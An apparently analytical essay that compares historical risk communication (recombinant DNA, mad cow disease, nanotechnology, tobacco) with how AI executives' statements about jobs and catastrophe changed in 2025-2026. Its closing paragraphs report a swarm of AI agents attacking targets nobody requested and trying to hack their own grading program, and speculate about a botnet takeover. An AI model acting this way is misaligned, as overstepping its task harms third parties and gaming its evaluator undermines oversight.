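Even before the 1974 letter, many scientists disliked the term "genetic engineering" because it sounded negative, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*. Once local opposition began, scientists also changed their emphasis. In a letter to Vellucci and the Cambridge council in July 1976, Berg recalled his early concern about the risks, then described the "far-reaching benefits" he expected. Scientists involved in local disputes often asked Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped organize Asilomar, how to counter opponents and defend the safety of the research.

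By October 1977 Berg had lowered his estimate of the risk itself. In February 1978 he drafted a successor to the 1974 letter, pointing out that more than 250 studies had used recombinant DNA with no sign of harm to people or the environment. Taken alone, that record was weak evidence against a rare disaster. With 95% confidence, 250 safe studies could rule out only a risk above about one in 84 per study, by the same calculation as for the 1,500 reactor-years without a nuclear catastrophe. Scientists were also avoiding the experiments that had worried them most, so the record was weaker evidence that looser rules would be safe.

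Berg had better evidence from research on the bacteria. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease agreed that foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. This strain survives poorly in the human gut. But some participants told the NIH afterward that they had not agreed about the danger of this strain passing its new genes to hardier wild bacteria. Supporters of looser rules quoted the agreement far more often than the reservation. In *Molecular Politics*, Wright treats the whole episode as political, with risk assessment helping to defuse the controversy and derail legislation.

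Politics affected when the biologists planned to announce their new view. While drafts of the 1978 letter circulated, Norton Zinder, who had also signed the original, suggested waiting until the controversy had died down. Berg was inclined to go ahead, but when he heard that Kennedy was withdrawing his bill, he wondered whether they still needed the letter. The bill's fate would not have mattered if their only aim had been to inform the public. They never published the letter.

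Even so, this looks mainly like an honest revision. Berg reminded the NIH's director in December 1979 that the Asilomar report had called for continuous review of the rules from the start, because the scientists who wrote it expected experience to change their views. The private assessments also moved in the same direction as the public ones. Later evidence was much stronger. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. A million safe experiments would lower the limit of one in 84 to about one in 330,000. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH through most of the controversy, argued that nobody should use this later record to judge the decisions made at Asilomar. Berg's candor in 1978 should likewise be judged by the evidence available then, which gave him fair grounds for lowering his estimate but not for certainty.

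Berg opposed legislation more firmly than his evidence justified. In 1974 he warned that nobody could fully predict how the new molecules would behave, but in January 1979 he wrote to Senator Harrison Schmitt that he was "unalterably and unequivocally opposed" to federal, state or local laws regulating the research. This doesn't show that Berg was hiding anything, because a person can consistently think that a risk deserves caution and that a law would handle it badly.

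The warning harmed the scientists less than they had feared. Congress passed none of the bills, and the NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the committee that oversaw the rules, wrote in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee had probably delayed the research by two or three years at most. Berg and Singer concluded that scientists had benefited from being forthright. But they were judging their own conduct, and nobody can know how the public would have reacted if it had first learned of the experiments from a critic.

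### British beef

Walters contrasted the biologists' warning with official assurances that beef was safe. In 1986 British veterinary scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from meat. In February 1989 a scientific panel advised the government that the risk to people appeared remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. Ministers and officials kept repeating that the risk appeared remote, but mostly left out the warning about the consequences.

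In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. Stephen Dorrell, a later health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk from beef". On March 20, 1996, Dorrell told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. They had most likely caught it from cattle with BSE.

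An inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials had sincerely believed the risk was remote. But they had been so preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction that they ran what the inquiry called a campaign of reassurance, which it judged a mistake. The Telegraph quotes the inquiry's description of "an approach whose object was sedation". The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* gives two motives, preventing consumer panic and protecting beef exports. These motives are hard to separate, because a panic at home would have given foreign buyers a reason to stop importing.

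Calling the risk "remote" was excusable if the speaker sincerely believed it, but Dorrell claimed more certainty than the government had when he said there was "no conceivable risk". A remote risk is still conceivable, and the 1989 panel had described what would follow if this one was real. Dorrell later called the phrase a mistake, according to the BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000), though he also said that scientists had given their advice in good faith.

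The reassurance may also have made beef more dangerous. In 1989 the government banned the brains, spinal cords and other high-risk parts of cattle from human food. Officials presented the ban as extra caution about meat that was already safe. The inquiry found that enforcement of such precautions had weakened because BSE was believed to pose no threat to people, and some slaughterhouses left pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses. TEPCO's promises of complete safety had likewise made it harder to justify new safeguards.

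By the time of the report, the new disease had probably killed 80 people. The government had destroyed 4.4 million cattle as a precaution, and the crisis had cost taxpayers more than £5 billion. The inquiry found that after the 1996 announcement, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk. The deaths would have caused some of that anger however carefully ministers had spoken. But if the government had said for years that it was unsure, it could have announced the ten cases without contradicting itself. According to the Health Foundation's summary, the inquiry recommended that officials be open about risks to people even when those risks seem unlikely.

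Just Food reports that Britain set up its Food Standards Agency in response to the crisis. The agency opened in April 2000, six months before the Phillips inquiry published its detailed account of what officials had said and known, so the disease and the 1996 announcement were enough to prompt the reform.

### Modified crops and the fear of public fear

Genetically modified soybeans from the United States reached Europe later in 1996, when British consumers had just learned that official assurances about food were unreliable. Opposition spread across the continent. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Monsanto had developed the soybeans, and in 1999 its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that many people had taken the company's confidence for arrogance.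 He changed his tone but did not say the crops were riskier than the company had claimed.

The promoters of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter, were determined to avoid a similar backlash. The sociologist Arie Rip studied their reasoning in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). The paper defines a folk theory as "a form of expectation, based in some experience, but not necessarily systematically checked". One such theory was that the public greets a new technology with "wow" but later turns to "yuck", as Europeans supposedly did with genetically modified crops. Many people in the field feared that a film of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's thriller about swarms of tiny machines, would set off a major backlash. Rip thought they were projecting far more fear onto the public than surveys had found, and called this "nanophobia-phobia". The physicist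 Richard Jones recounts this in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*.

Surveys support Rip. *Imagining nanotechnology* (Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues, 2005) reported that when people in the United States were asked if nanotechnology would improve their way of life, 50% said yes and 35% didn't know. In Europe, 29% said yes and 53% didn't know. Most Europeans had no opinion to fear yet, although unformed opinions can quickly turn hostile. Modified crops were also a questionable model. In *Narratives for Nanotech*, Toumey (2005) observed that people tell stories about past technologies in the hope that the future will resemble them, and a blog post on Rip's paper, *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006), questioned whether the crops were the best story for understanding nanotechnology.

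Fear of a backlash changed what promoters did. In Rip's view, those in Europe made much more modest claims than their American counterparts. Research institutions also brought in ethicists and social scientists. *The larger world of nano* (Mody, 2008) described a field studying the ethical and social issues of nanotechnology that had barely existed before 2003 and by 2008 had its own journal and professional society. In 2007 the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published a joint procedure for assessing the risks of nanomaterials and sharing the results, which is some evidence that fear of hostility can make companies more open.

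Fewer companies were willing to hand over data. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked manufacturers to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made. A year later, the agency estimated that the reports had left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. This suggests that the industry found it easier to pay for research on ethics than to publish lists of what it made. It doesn't prove that companies were hiding dangers, since they may have wanted to protect trade secrets or avoid paperwork.

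In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines built with nanotechnology might one day consume the living world. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2003 that such machines were chemically impossible and told Drexler that he and others had "scared our children". Smalley had a motive to play down the danger, because he promoted nanotechnology and plainly disliked public alarm. But he also gave technical reasons for his view, and his motive doesn't show that he privately thought the danger was real.

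### Tobacco companies had other reasons

Cigarette companies understated their product's risks long before the public turned against them. In 1953, when nearly half of American adults smoked, newspapers reported that cigarette tar had caused cancer in mice. The heads of the largest companies met with John W. Hill, a public relations adviser, that December. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how Hill persuaded them to fund science and use it to create doubt. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it in more than 400 newspapers on January 4, 1954, under the heading "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers".

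The advertisement said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and added: "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." Eleven months earlier, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. One chemist's review doesn't establish what the chief executives believed, and in 1954 some independent scientists still had doubts. As the evidence grew, it became much less plausible that the executives sincerely doubted the link.

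Nicotine is a clearer comparison. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In a 1969 document, Brown & Williamson called doubt "our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind.

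These documents suggest that tobacco companies were driven more by sales and lawsuits than by fear of an angry public. The Frank Statement addressed worried customers, who could stop buying cigarettes but mostly wanted to keep smoking. Lawsuits soon gave companies another reason to deny the risks. In 1970 David Hardy, a lawyer who defended the industry, warned that remarks by scientists at Brown & Williamson's British parent company threatened the defense, because jurors were unlikely to accept fine distinctions about what the scientists had meant. Hostility later grew, and companies began to worry about politicians too. *Harmful Marketing* describes a campaign that supposedly helped parents stop their children from smoking. The industry ran it in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people, and its real purpose was to reassure political leaders that they didn't need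 to regulate.

Tobacco companies had reason to deny the dangers of smoking whether or not the public was hostile to them. An AI developer with a profitable product could have the same incentive, so a misleading statement alone isn't enough to show that backlash caused it. It would be better evidence if the developer's statements became more misleading as hostility rose while its sales and legal risks stayed about the same.

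Lawsuits also exposed the concealment. Two settlements in 1998 and a later federal racketeering ruling forced the companies to publish internal documents, though they still withhold some as privileged or confidential, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. The first important federal rule came before these disclosures, in 1965, when Congress required warning labels after the Surgeon General had reviewed the published science. Full federal regulation of tobacco products came only in 2009, after the public had been able to read the companies' files for a decade.

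### Motives, exposure and rules

| Case | Main motives | Public statement | How the facts emerged | Regulatory result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Safety, and keeping control of the research | Warned of possible hazards, then said that experience had lowered the risk | Scientists announced the concern, and experiments turned up no harm | NIH rules within two years, relaxed from 1978; no national law |
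| British beef | Preventing panic and protecting the beef trade | Beef was safe | People fell ill, and an inquiry examined government records | A new food agency in 2000 |
| Modified crops and nanotechnology | Avoiding a repeat of the reaction to the crops | More modest promises and more talk of ethics | No major hidden hazard of nanotechnology came to light | No new crop approvals in Europe for six years; voluntary reporting for nanomaterials |
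| Tobacco | Sales and lawsuits | Nobody had proved harm | Independent research, then lawsuits that released internal documents | Warning labels from 1966, settlements in 1998 and federal regulation in 2009 |

British ministers and tobacco executives both told the public that a dangerous product was safe. Only their private records show that most of the ministers believed this, while some of the tobacco companies' staff knew the product was dangerous. The Phillips inquiry published its findings less than five years after the 1996 announcement. Smokers waited more than forty years after the Frank Statement for most of the tobacco files, and got them because people who had been harmed could sue.

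The biologists are a partial exception to the idea that new rules follow a scandal rather than a warning. They got rules within two years of their letter, without an accident, and those who had given the warning helped write them. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees this kind of self-regulation as Asilomar's real legacy. It worked partly because the NIH could cut off funding for most of the laboratories involved. No public agency has that power over AI developers, which get their money from investors and customers. The biologists were also lucky that the hazard they had announced turned out to be small. If an outbreak had followed, critics would have quoted the 1974 letter as proof that the biologists had known the danger and gone ahead anyway.

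## Have AI developers changed what they say about jobs?

Several AI executives have gone from alarm to reassurance about jobs, and they did so faster than Paul Berg revised his view of his own field's experiments. Berg warned the public in 1974 and had lowered his estimate of the danger by 1977, after specialists had studied the bacteria. Some of the executives changed their tone in spring 2026, within weeks of the attack on Sam Altman's home and while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the job market had held up better than some of them expected, so they had an honest reason to sound calmer as well as self-interested ones.

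### Amodei's warnings

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He urged AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the danger, and said AI's producers had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue from each use of a model. Amodei had spent the day of the interview on stage promoting Anthropic's new models, and he acknowledged that critics dismissed such warnings as hype.

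Amodei was no milder in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed massive job loss among the essay's warnings. Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could create a lasting underclass of unemployed or badly paid people, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

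On May 5, 2026, Amodei shared a stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic event on financial services. This time he talked about the Jevons paradox, a 19th-century economist's observation that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because efficiency made coal cheaper to use. Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% could expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. But he added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, which might cause "this big disruption". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, offered two explanations for the new tone. Either new evidence had changed Amodei's mind, or his old warnings had become too damaging socially and politically.

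A month later, Amodei sounded gloomier again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" whatever anyone did, and that this might be an intrinsic property of the technology. In a footnote, he warned that the pace of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox, the idea he had used to reassure people in May. He said he had warned about jobs to help policymakers and companies prepare, and denied trying to be a "prophet of doom". He also proposed wage insurance, tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs and, if the losses proved large and permanent, long-term income support.

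Amodei therefore never withdrew his warning. He stressed the hopeful case to an audience interested in finance and the gloomy one in a policy essay, and both times he said that AI's speed could undermine the hopeful case. That looks mostly like a change of emphasis, but the June essay's discussion of jobs contains no estimate of how many jobs will go, how high unemployment will rise or when. Readers can't tell whether Amodei had lowered his estimates or only stopped giving them.

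Some of his colleagues didn't sound calmer either. In late May, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that there was "a real possibility" AI would displace human labor "at very large scale" (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, 2026). In July, another co-founder, Jack Clark, joined nearly 200 economists and researchers in warning that AI could displace many workers within a decade (Herrera, *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up*, 2026).

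### Altman, Suleyman and Huang

Altman changed his position more clearly. He told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", and complained that many people working on AI "pretend that it's only going to be good". Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* compared these remarks with what he said in 2026. He had also been optimistic before 2026, though, predicting in a 2024 essay prosperity that people today would find unimaginable.

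On May 26, 2026, the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia interviewed Altman at a conference in Sydney. Altman said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he also defended his earlier warnings, saying he had seen a real risk and that "it still may" happen.

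Altman said he changed his mind partly because he had let an AI answer his messages and discovered how much people, including him, cared about dealing with a person. That explanation is believable, but he cited no employment figures, and his experience is weak evidence about the world's job market.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called AI models "fundamentally labor-replacing tools" in 2024. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer. Fortune (2026) took this to mean that new law and business graduates would soon have poor job prospects. In a podcast released on June 8 (Mousicos, 2026), Suleyman pointed out that he had said "tasks" and added, "So that does not mean jobs."

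The full quotation in Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* supports his account of what he said. His February forecast was about tasks, and he didn't withdraw it in June. But a listener who heard that AI would soon do most of an accountant's work could reasonably conclude that there would be fewer accountants, and he didn't correct that impression until four months later. His correction is also hard to reconcile with his 2024 description of AI as replacing labor.

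Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, has criticized others for giving much the same career advice he once gave. He had said that the industry's job was to make computers so easy to use that "nobody has to program", and had suggested that young people study subjects such as biology or farming instead of coding. In 2026 he told the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that "doomers" who discouraged people from becoming software engineers would cause a shortage of engineers. He compared this to old predictions that AI would replace radiologists, who are now in short supply. In his view, a radiologist's job is to care for patients, and reading scans is a task within that job.

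### Lehane and OpenAI's economists

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said in 2025 that it was important to "really be straight up" about "cohorts that potentially get displaced", according to Gizmodo. In April 2026, a week after the attack on Altman's home, he criticized irresponsible talk about AI and told the San Francisco Standard that such ideas "do have consequences", Angelo reported. He complained about extreme optimists as well as doomers. Naming the workers at risk is consistent with objecting to wild predictions, but in April Lehane emphasized how good AI would be for families.

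In May, Axios (2026) reported his view that bad politics could crush AI companies if they didn't find ways to share the wealth they created, as Alaska shares oil revenue with its residents. This is unusually direct evidence that someone who shapes OpenAI's public message was thinking about hostility. But the remedy he proposed in that interview, sharing money, wouldn't require anyone to deny that jobs will disappear.

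Lehane also has influence over OpenAI's research on jobs, because the company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reports to him. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative economic findings. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describe the dispute. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left in September with a farewell message that described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left. Anonymous sources said the company preferred positive findings, such as an estimate that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day.

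OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji in 2024, and that this work covered disruptions as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that because the company was also putting AI into the world, people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant that researchers should offer solutions alongside bad news, or that the company should hold back bad news until it had solutions.

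Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, linked the problem more directly to public attention when he left in October 2024. He wrote that the company had become "so high-profile, and its outputs reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team he led. Brundage left a year and a half before the attack on Altman's home, so the events of 2026 can't have caused the restrictions he described. Scrutiny can therefore discourage publication well before it becomes outright hostility.

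OpenAI has since published *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (April 25, 2026), which sorts 921 occupations covering 148 million American jobs by whether AI is likely to automate them, reorganize them, help them grow or change them little. Its publication rules out a complete ban on discussing job losses, but OpenAI could still be choosing which findings to release, and outsiders can't see what it hasn't published. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a particular study that OpenAI blocked, so the accusation remains plausible but unproven.

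### Four explanations and what they predict

David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, gave *The Wall Street Journal* a charitable and an uncharitable explanation for AI executives' calmer tone. A July 2026 summary of the *Journal*'s report by the Chinese news site Ifeng quotes him as suggesting that executives may have noticed the labor market wasn't changing as fast as they had expected. He also thought they might have realized that saying a great new product will destroy the economy is "simply bad business," as Tech Brew quoted him in English.

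Warning about job losses could be bad for business because it angers the public or because it worries investors before a share sale. Executives might also have changed their minds without seeing new employment figures, if they came to believe that automating tasks doesn't eliminate jobs. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When the tone softens | What executives say privately | Companies under less pressure |
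|---|---|---|---|
| Public hostility | After protests, threats or bad polls | Forecasts stay grim | Little change |
| Coming share sales | In the months before a sale | Forecasts stay grim | Companies with no sale planned don't change |
| Mild labor data | After the data arrive, whatever the public mood | Forecasts improve too | The same change |
| A new view of tasks and jobs | After research or experience that supports it | Forecasts improve, and people can explain why | The same change among anyone the argument persuades |

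### Hostility and share sales

Public hostility best explains the timing of Lehane's remarks, which came a week after the attack. Altman and Suleyman followed within two months. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had already changed his message. In 2025 he said AI would shrink Amazon's workforce, and by February 2026 he said it could create jobs. Amodei's case fits this explanation even less well, because he renewed his warning in June while the public was still hostile. He rejected the idea that AI needed "better marketing" and described public concern as "democratic accountability working as it should".

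Amodei may have less to lose from alarming people, because he wants the government to regulate AI. He wrote that the backlash had helped make policymakers unusually open to new policies. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to win favorable regulation. Whether or not the accusation was fair, public fear helps developers that want new rules and hurts those that don't, so the same backlash could lead Anthropic to say more about the risk to jobs and OpenAI to say less.

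Private statements provide a little evidence that some AI executives held back in public, but they date from a year before the attack, too early to show its effect. When Amodei gave his 2025 interview, Axios reported that other leading AI executives had privately expressed the same concern about jobs. Axios didn't name them, so nobody can check whether they were the same people who sounded reassuring in 2026. Internal forecasts from OpenAI or Microsoft for spring 2026 would be much more useful.

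Axios found that companies that mostly use AI, rather than develop it, also grew careful about linking it to layoffs. They face less hostility than developers do, but they still have to consider employees and customers, so they are a poor comparison group. Despite this caution, by August employers had blamed AI for nearly 113,000 job cuts announced in 2026, about 24% of the total, and AI had been the most common reason given for five months in a row. Some employers may have blamed AI to look modern, while others avoided mentioning it for fear of an outcry, so these figures don't measure how many jobs AI eliminated.

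The share-sale explanation fits Altman's timing. Reuters reported that when he spoke in Sydney, OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for a public offering within weeks and might seek a $1 trillion valuation. Anthropic had also filed by June, according to Gizmodo, yet Amodei published his gloomier essay that month. Like Altman, Suleyman and Huang sounded more reassuring, although their companies, Microsoft and Nvidia, had been publicly traded for decades and had no such sale coming.

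Optimism about jobs may not help AI companies sell shares. Angelo suggested that predictions of mass automation may help justify their high valuations. Investors might still worry that mass unemployment would lead to new taxes or regulation. Anthropic's prospectus is a better guide than its executives' speeches to what the company thinks investors need to know.

### What the labor data can explain

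American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, slightly lower than in March. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay in July drawing on 18 months of the company's research. He found no significant effect of AI on the labor market. Unemployment had not risen faster among people whose jobs contained many tasks that customers automated with Claude, Anthropic's model. He also didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later.

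McCrory's findings make it harder to accuse Anthropic of understating the risk to jobs. The company published data showing milder effects than its chief executive, Amodei, had warned of, and a critic could use them to argue that he exaggerates. But McCrory was describing the present and the following year, while Amodei was looking up to five years ahead from 2025, at more capable models. McCrory also accepted that the effects could be far larger if AI began to automate innovation.

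Chief executives in other industries had become more optimistic before the AI developers did. The consulting firm EY-Parthenon found that in January 2025 about 46% expected AI to lead to job cuts, according to Tech Brew. The share had fallen to 24% by December 2025, and Ifeng reported 20% in May 2026. The public was already wary of AI in 2025, but most of the fall came before the attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's planned share sale. The fall is good evidence that ordinary experience with AI had lowered expectations. Tech Brew reported that many executives found that AI performed worse than they had hoped or were still learning how to use it.

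The data had not proved the grimmest forecasts wrong, however. Amodei's period of one to five years ran from May 2026 to May 2030, so it hadn't even begun when he cited the Jevons paradox. Suleyman's ran from February to August 2027. Suppose an executive believes there is a 50% chance of a jobs crisis within five years, and that it is equally likely to start in any of them. After one quiet year, the chance that it is still coming should fall to:

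(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

A drop from 50% to 44% would justify a slightly calmer speech, but not dismissing the danger, unless the executive had other reasons. Altman's admission that the risk "still may" come true fits the data better than his prediction that there would be no jobs apocalypse.

The evidence was also least reassuring for young workers, the group Amodei had warned about. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and his colleagues reported in 2025 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had dropped 16% relative to less exposed workers. McCrory, too, noted that hiring of young people in such jobs had weakened. In June 2026 the California Policy Lab found no statewide jump in unemployment claims from exposed occupations, but more claims from college-educated workers in the most exposed jobs.

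Other figures looked better. In May, Axios reported that job openings for software engineers on the website Indeed had risen more than 18% in a year, while openings overall had fallen 4.3%. Ramp, a financial services firm, studied more than 21,000 American companies and found that those spending the most on AI had expanded their staff by 10% over two years and their entry-level hiring by 12%. Ramp's economist acknowledged that many of these companies were already growing fast. Brynjolfsson pointed out that they might also be taking business from rivals, so their employment could rise even if occupations exposed to AI shrank across the economy. In July, employers unexpectedly cut 23,000 jobs, though one month's total isn't enough to determine whether AI was responsible.

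### Can tasks disappear without jobs?

In an April study, a month before Altman's appearance in Sydney, OpenAI had already argued that an occupation could survive even if AI could do many of its tasks, because customers may want a human, institutions may need someone to hold accountable, or the work may require physical presence. Altman's experience with his messages was a small example of wanting a human. OpenAI also said that lower prices could increase demand enough for employment to grow. McCrory said that no occupation in the Labor Department's database had all of its tasks handled by Claude, and that complex work still needed people to direct the AI and catch its errors.

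These are good reasons to doubt that automating most of a job will automatically eliminate it, but they don't settle how many people will keep theirs. If pay and working hours stay the same, a simple way to estimate this is:

new employment / old employment = growth in demand / growth in output per worker

If AI makes each lawyer ten times as productive and clients buy four times as much legal work, firms need only 40% as many lawyers. They need the same number only if demand also grows tenfold. Even then, many lawyers could spend years out of work if the productivity gain takes two years and demand takes twenty to catch up. Whether Amodei's reassuring theory would work therefore depended largely on speed, which he had raised as a caveat.

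The distinction between tasks and jobs was already familiar before 2026. The mistaken prediction about radiologists was about ten years old by then, and in 2023 Altman had scorned people who claimed AI would be "only" a supplement to human work. The quiet labor market is the most likely reason he later found the argument more persuasive. Bad publicity may also have helped, since people often accept an argument more readily when it suits them, though that wouldn't make him insincere.

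Mild labor data explain more of the change than any other cause, because they account for the early shift among executives outside the AI industry. Hostility probably influenced how OpenAI presented its views, especially through Lehane. But none of these public statements shows that an executive privately expected more job losses than he admitted.

### Autumn 2026

By late October Altman was again saying that AI would upend jobs, though he said young people who started businesses could benefit, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Are Lame for Not Worshipping AI*, reported that he called the disruption of the job market a good thing. In May he had been glad that AI had eliminated fewer jobs than he expected, but now he accepted that the disruption would be large and argued that it was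 welcome.

This fits better with an executive who wanted people to use his products and start companies with them than with one whom hostility had taught to soothe people. Adults under 30 were among the most worried about AI and jobs, and a speaker trying to calm them would be unlikely to say that they disappointed him. Altman may also have played down the harm without playing down the number of jobs affected, since people who lose a job and people who found a company both count as disrupted, though only the founders are likely to call it a good thing.

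## Have AI developers changed what they say about catastrophe?

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei sounded calmer about jobs in May 2026, but by September both were warning that people could lose control of AI. The amplification framework instead suggests that warnings of catastrophe would fade before warnings about jobs.

### The extinction statement and after

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it.

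Altman had expressed this fear before he had an AI company to promote. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But in November 2023, six months after signing the statement, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and expected "the best world ever". His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, didn't mention extinction and named only one downside, disruption to the labor market.

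Public worry about AI had jumped between 2022 and 2023, so hostility could explain why Altman softened his warnings. But OpenAI had also become a large business with investors to please, and legislators had begun to write rules for it. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Altman may also have found it reassuring that ChatGPT mostly did what people asked. Without OpenAI's internal forecasts from those years, outsiders can't tell whether he revised his view or only stopped talking about it.

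Hassabis has been more guarded about catastrophe than Altman or Amodei, but he hasn't stopped discussing it. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the chance of disaster was "definitely non-zero", and declined to give a number.

### Amodei's odds

In an October 2023 podcast, Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. On stage in September 2025, he said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". He gave these figures when interviewers asked, and Anthropic did little to publicize them. He sounded less urgent with lawmakers, telling them that the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks made them hard to address through policy.

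Amodei also disliked his reputation for gloom. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on the benefits of AI, partly to counter it. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said on a podcast in July 2025, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. He called the argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense".

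In January 2026, Amodei returned to the dangers at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, although politicians had become more interested in AI's opportunities. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he warned that models might soon help someone with a general science degree make a biological weapon if developers didn't add safeguards.

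In the January essay, Amodei also adjusted his message to avoid a bad reaction. He complained that sensational voices had dominated the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024 and made a backlash inevitable. He also thought calling for extreme measures "simply leads to backlash", so he favored limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. But he was worried about a backlash against people who warn about AI, while the hostility of 2026 was mostly toward the companies that build it. His worry affected the rules he asked for more clearly than how dangerous he said AI was.

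### September 2026

Early in September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) noted in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that he wasn't the first AI employee to quit over safety. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

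Three days after the resignation made news, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

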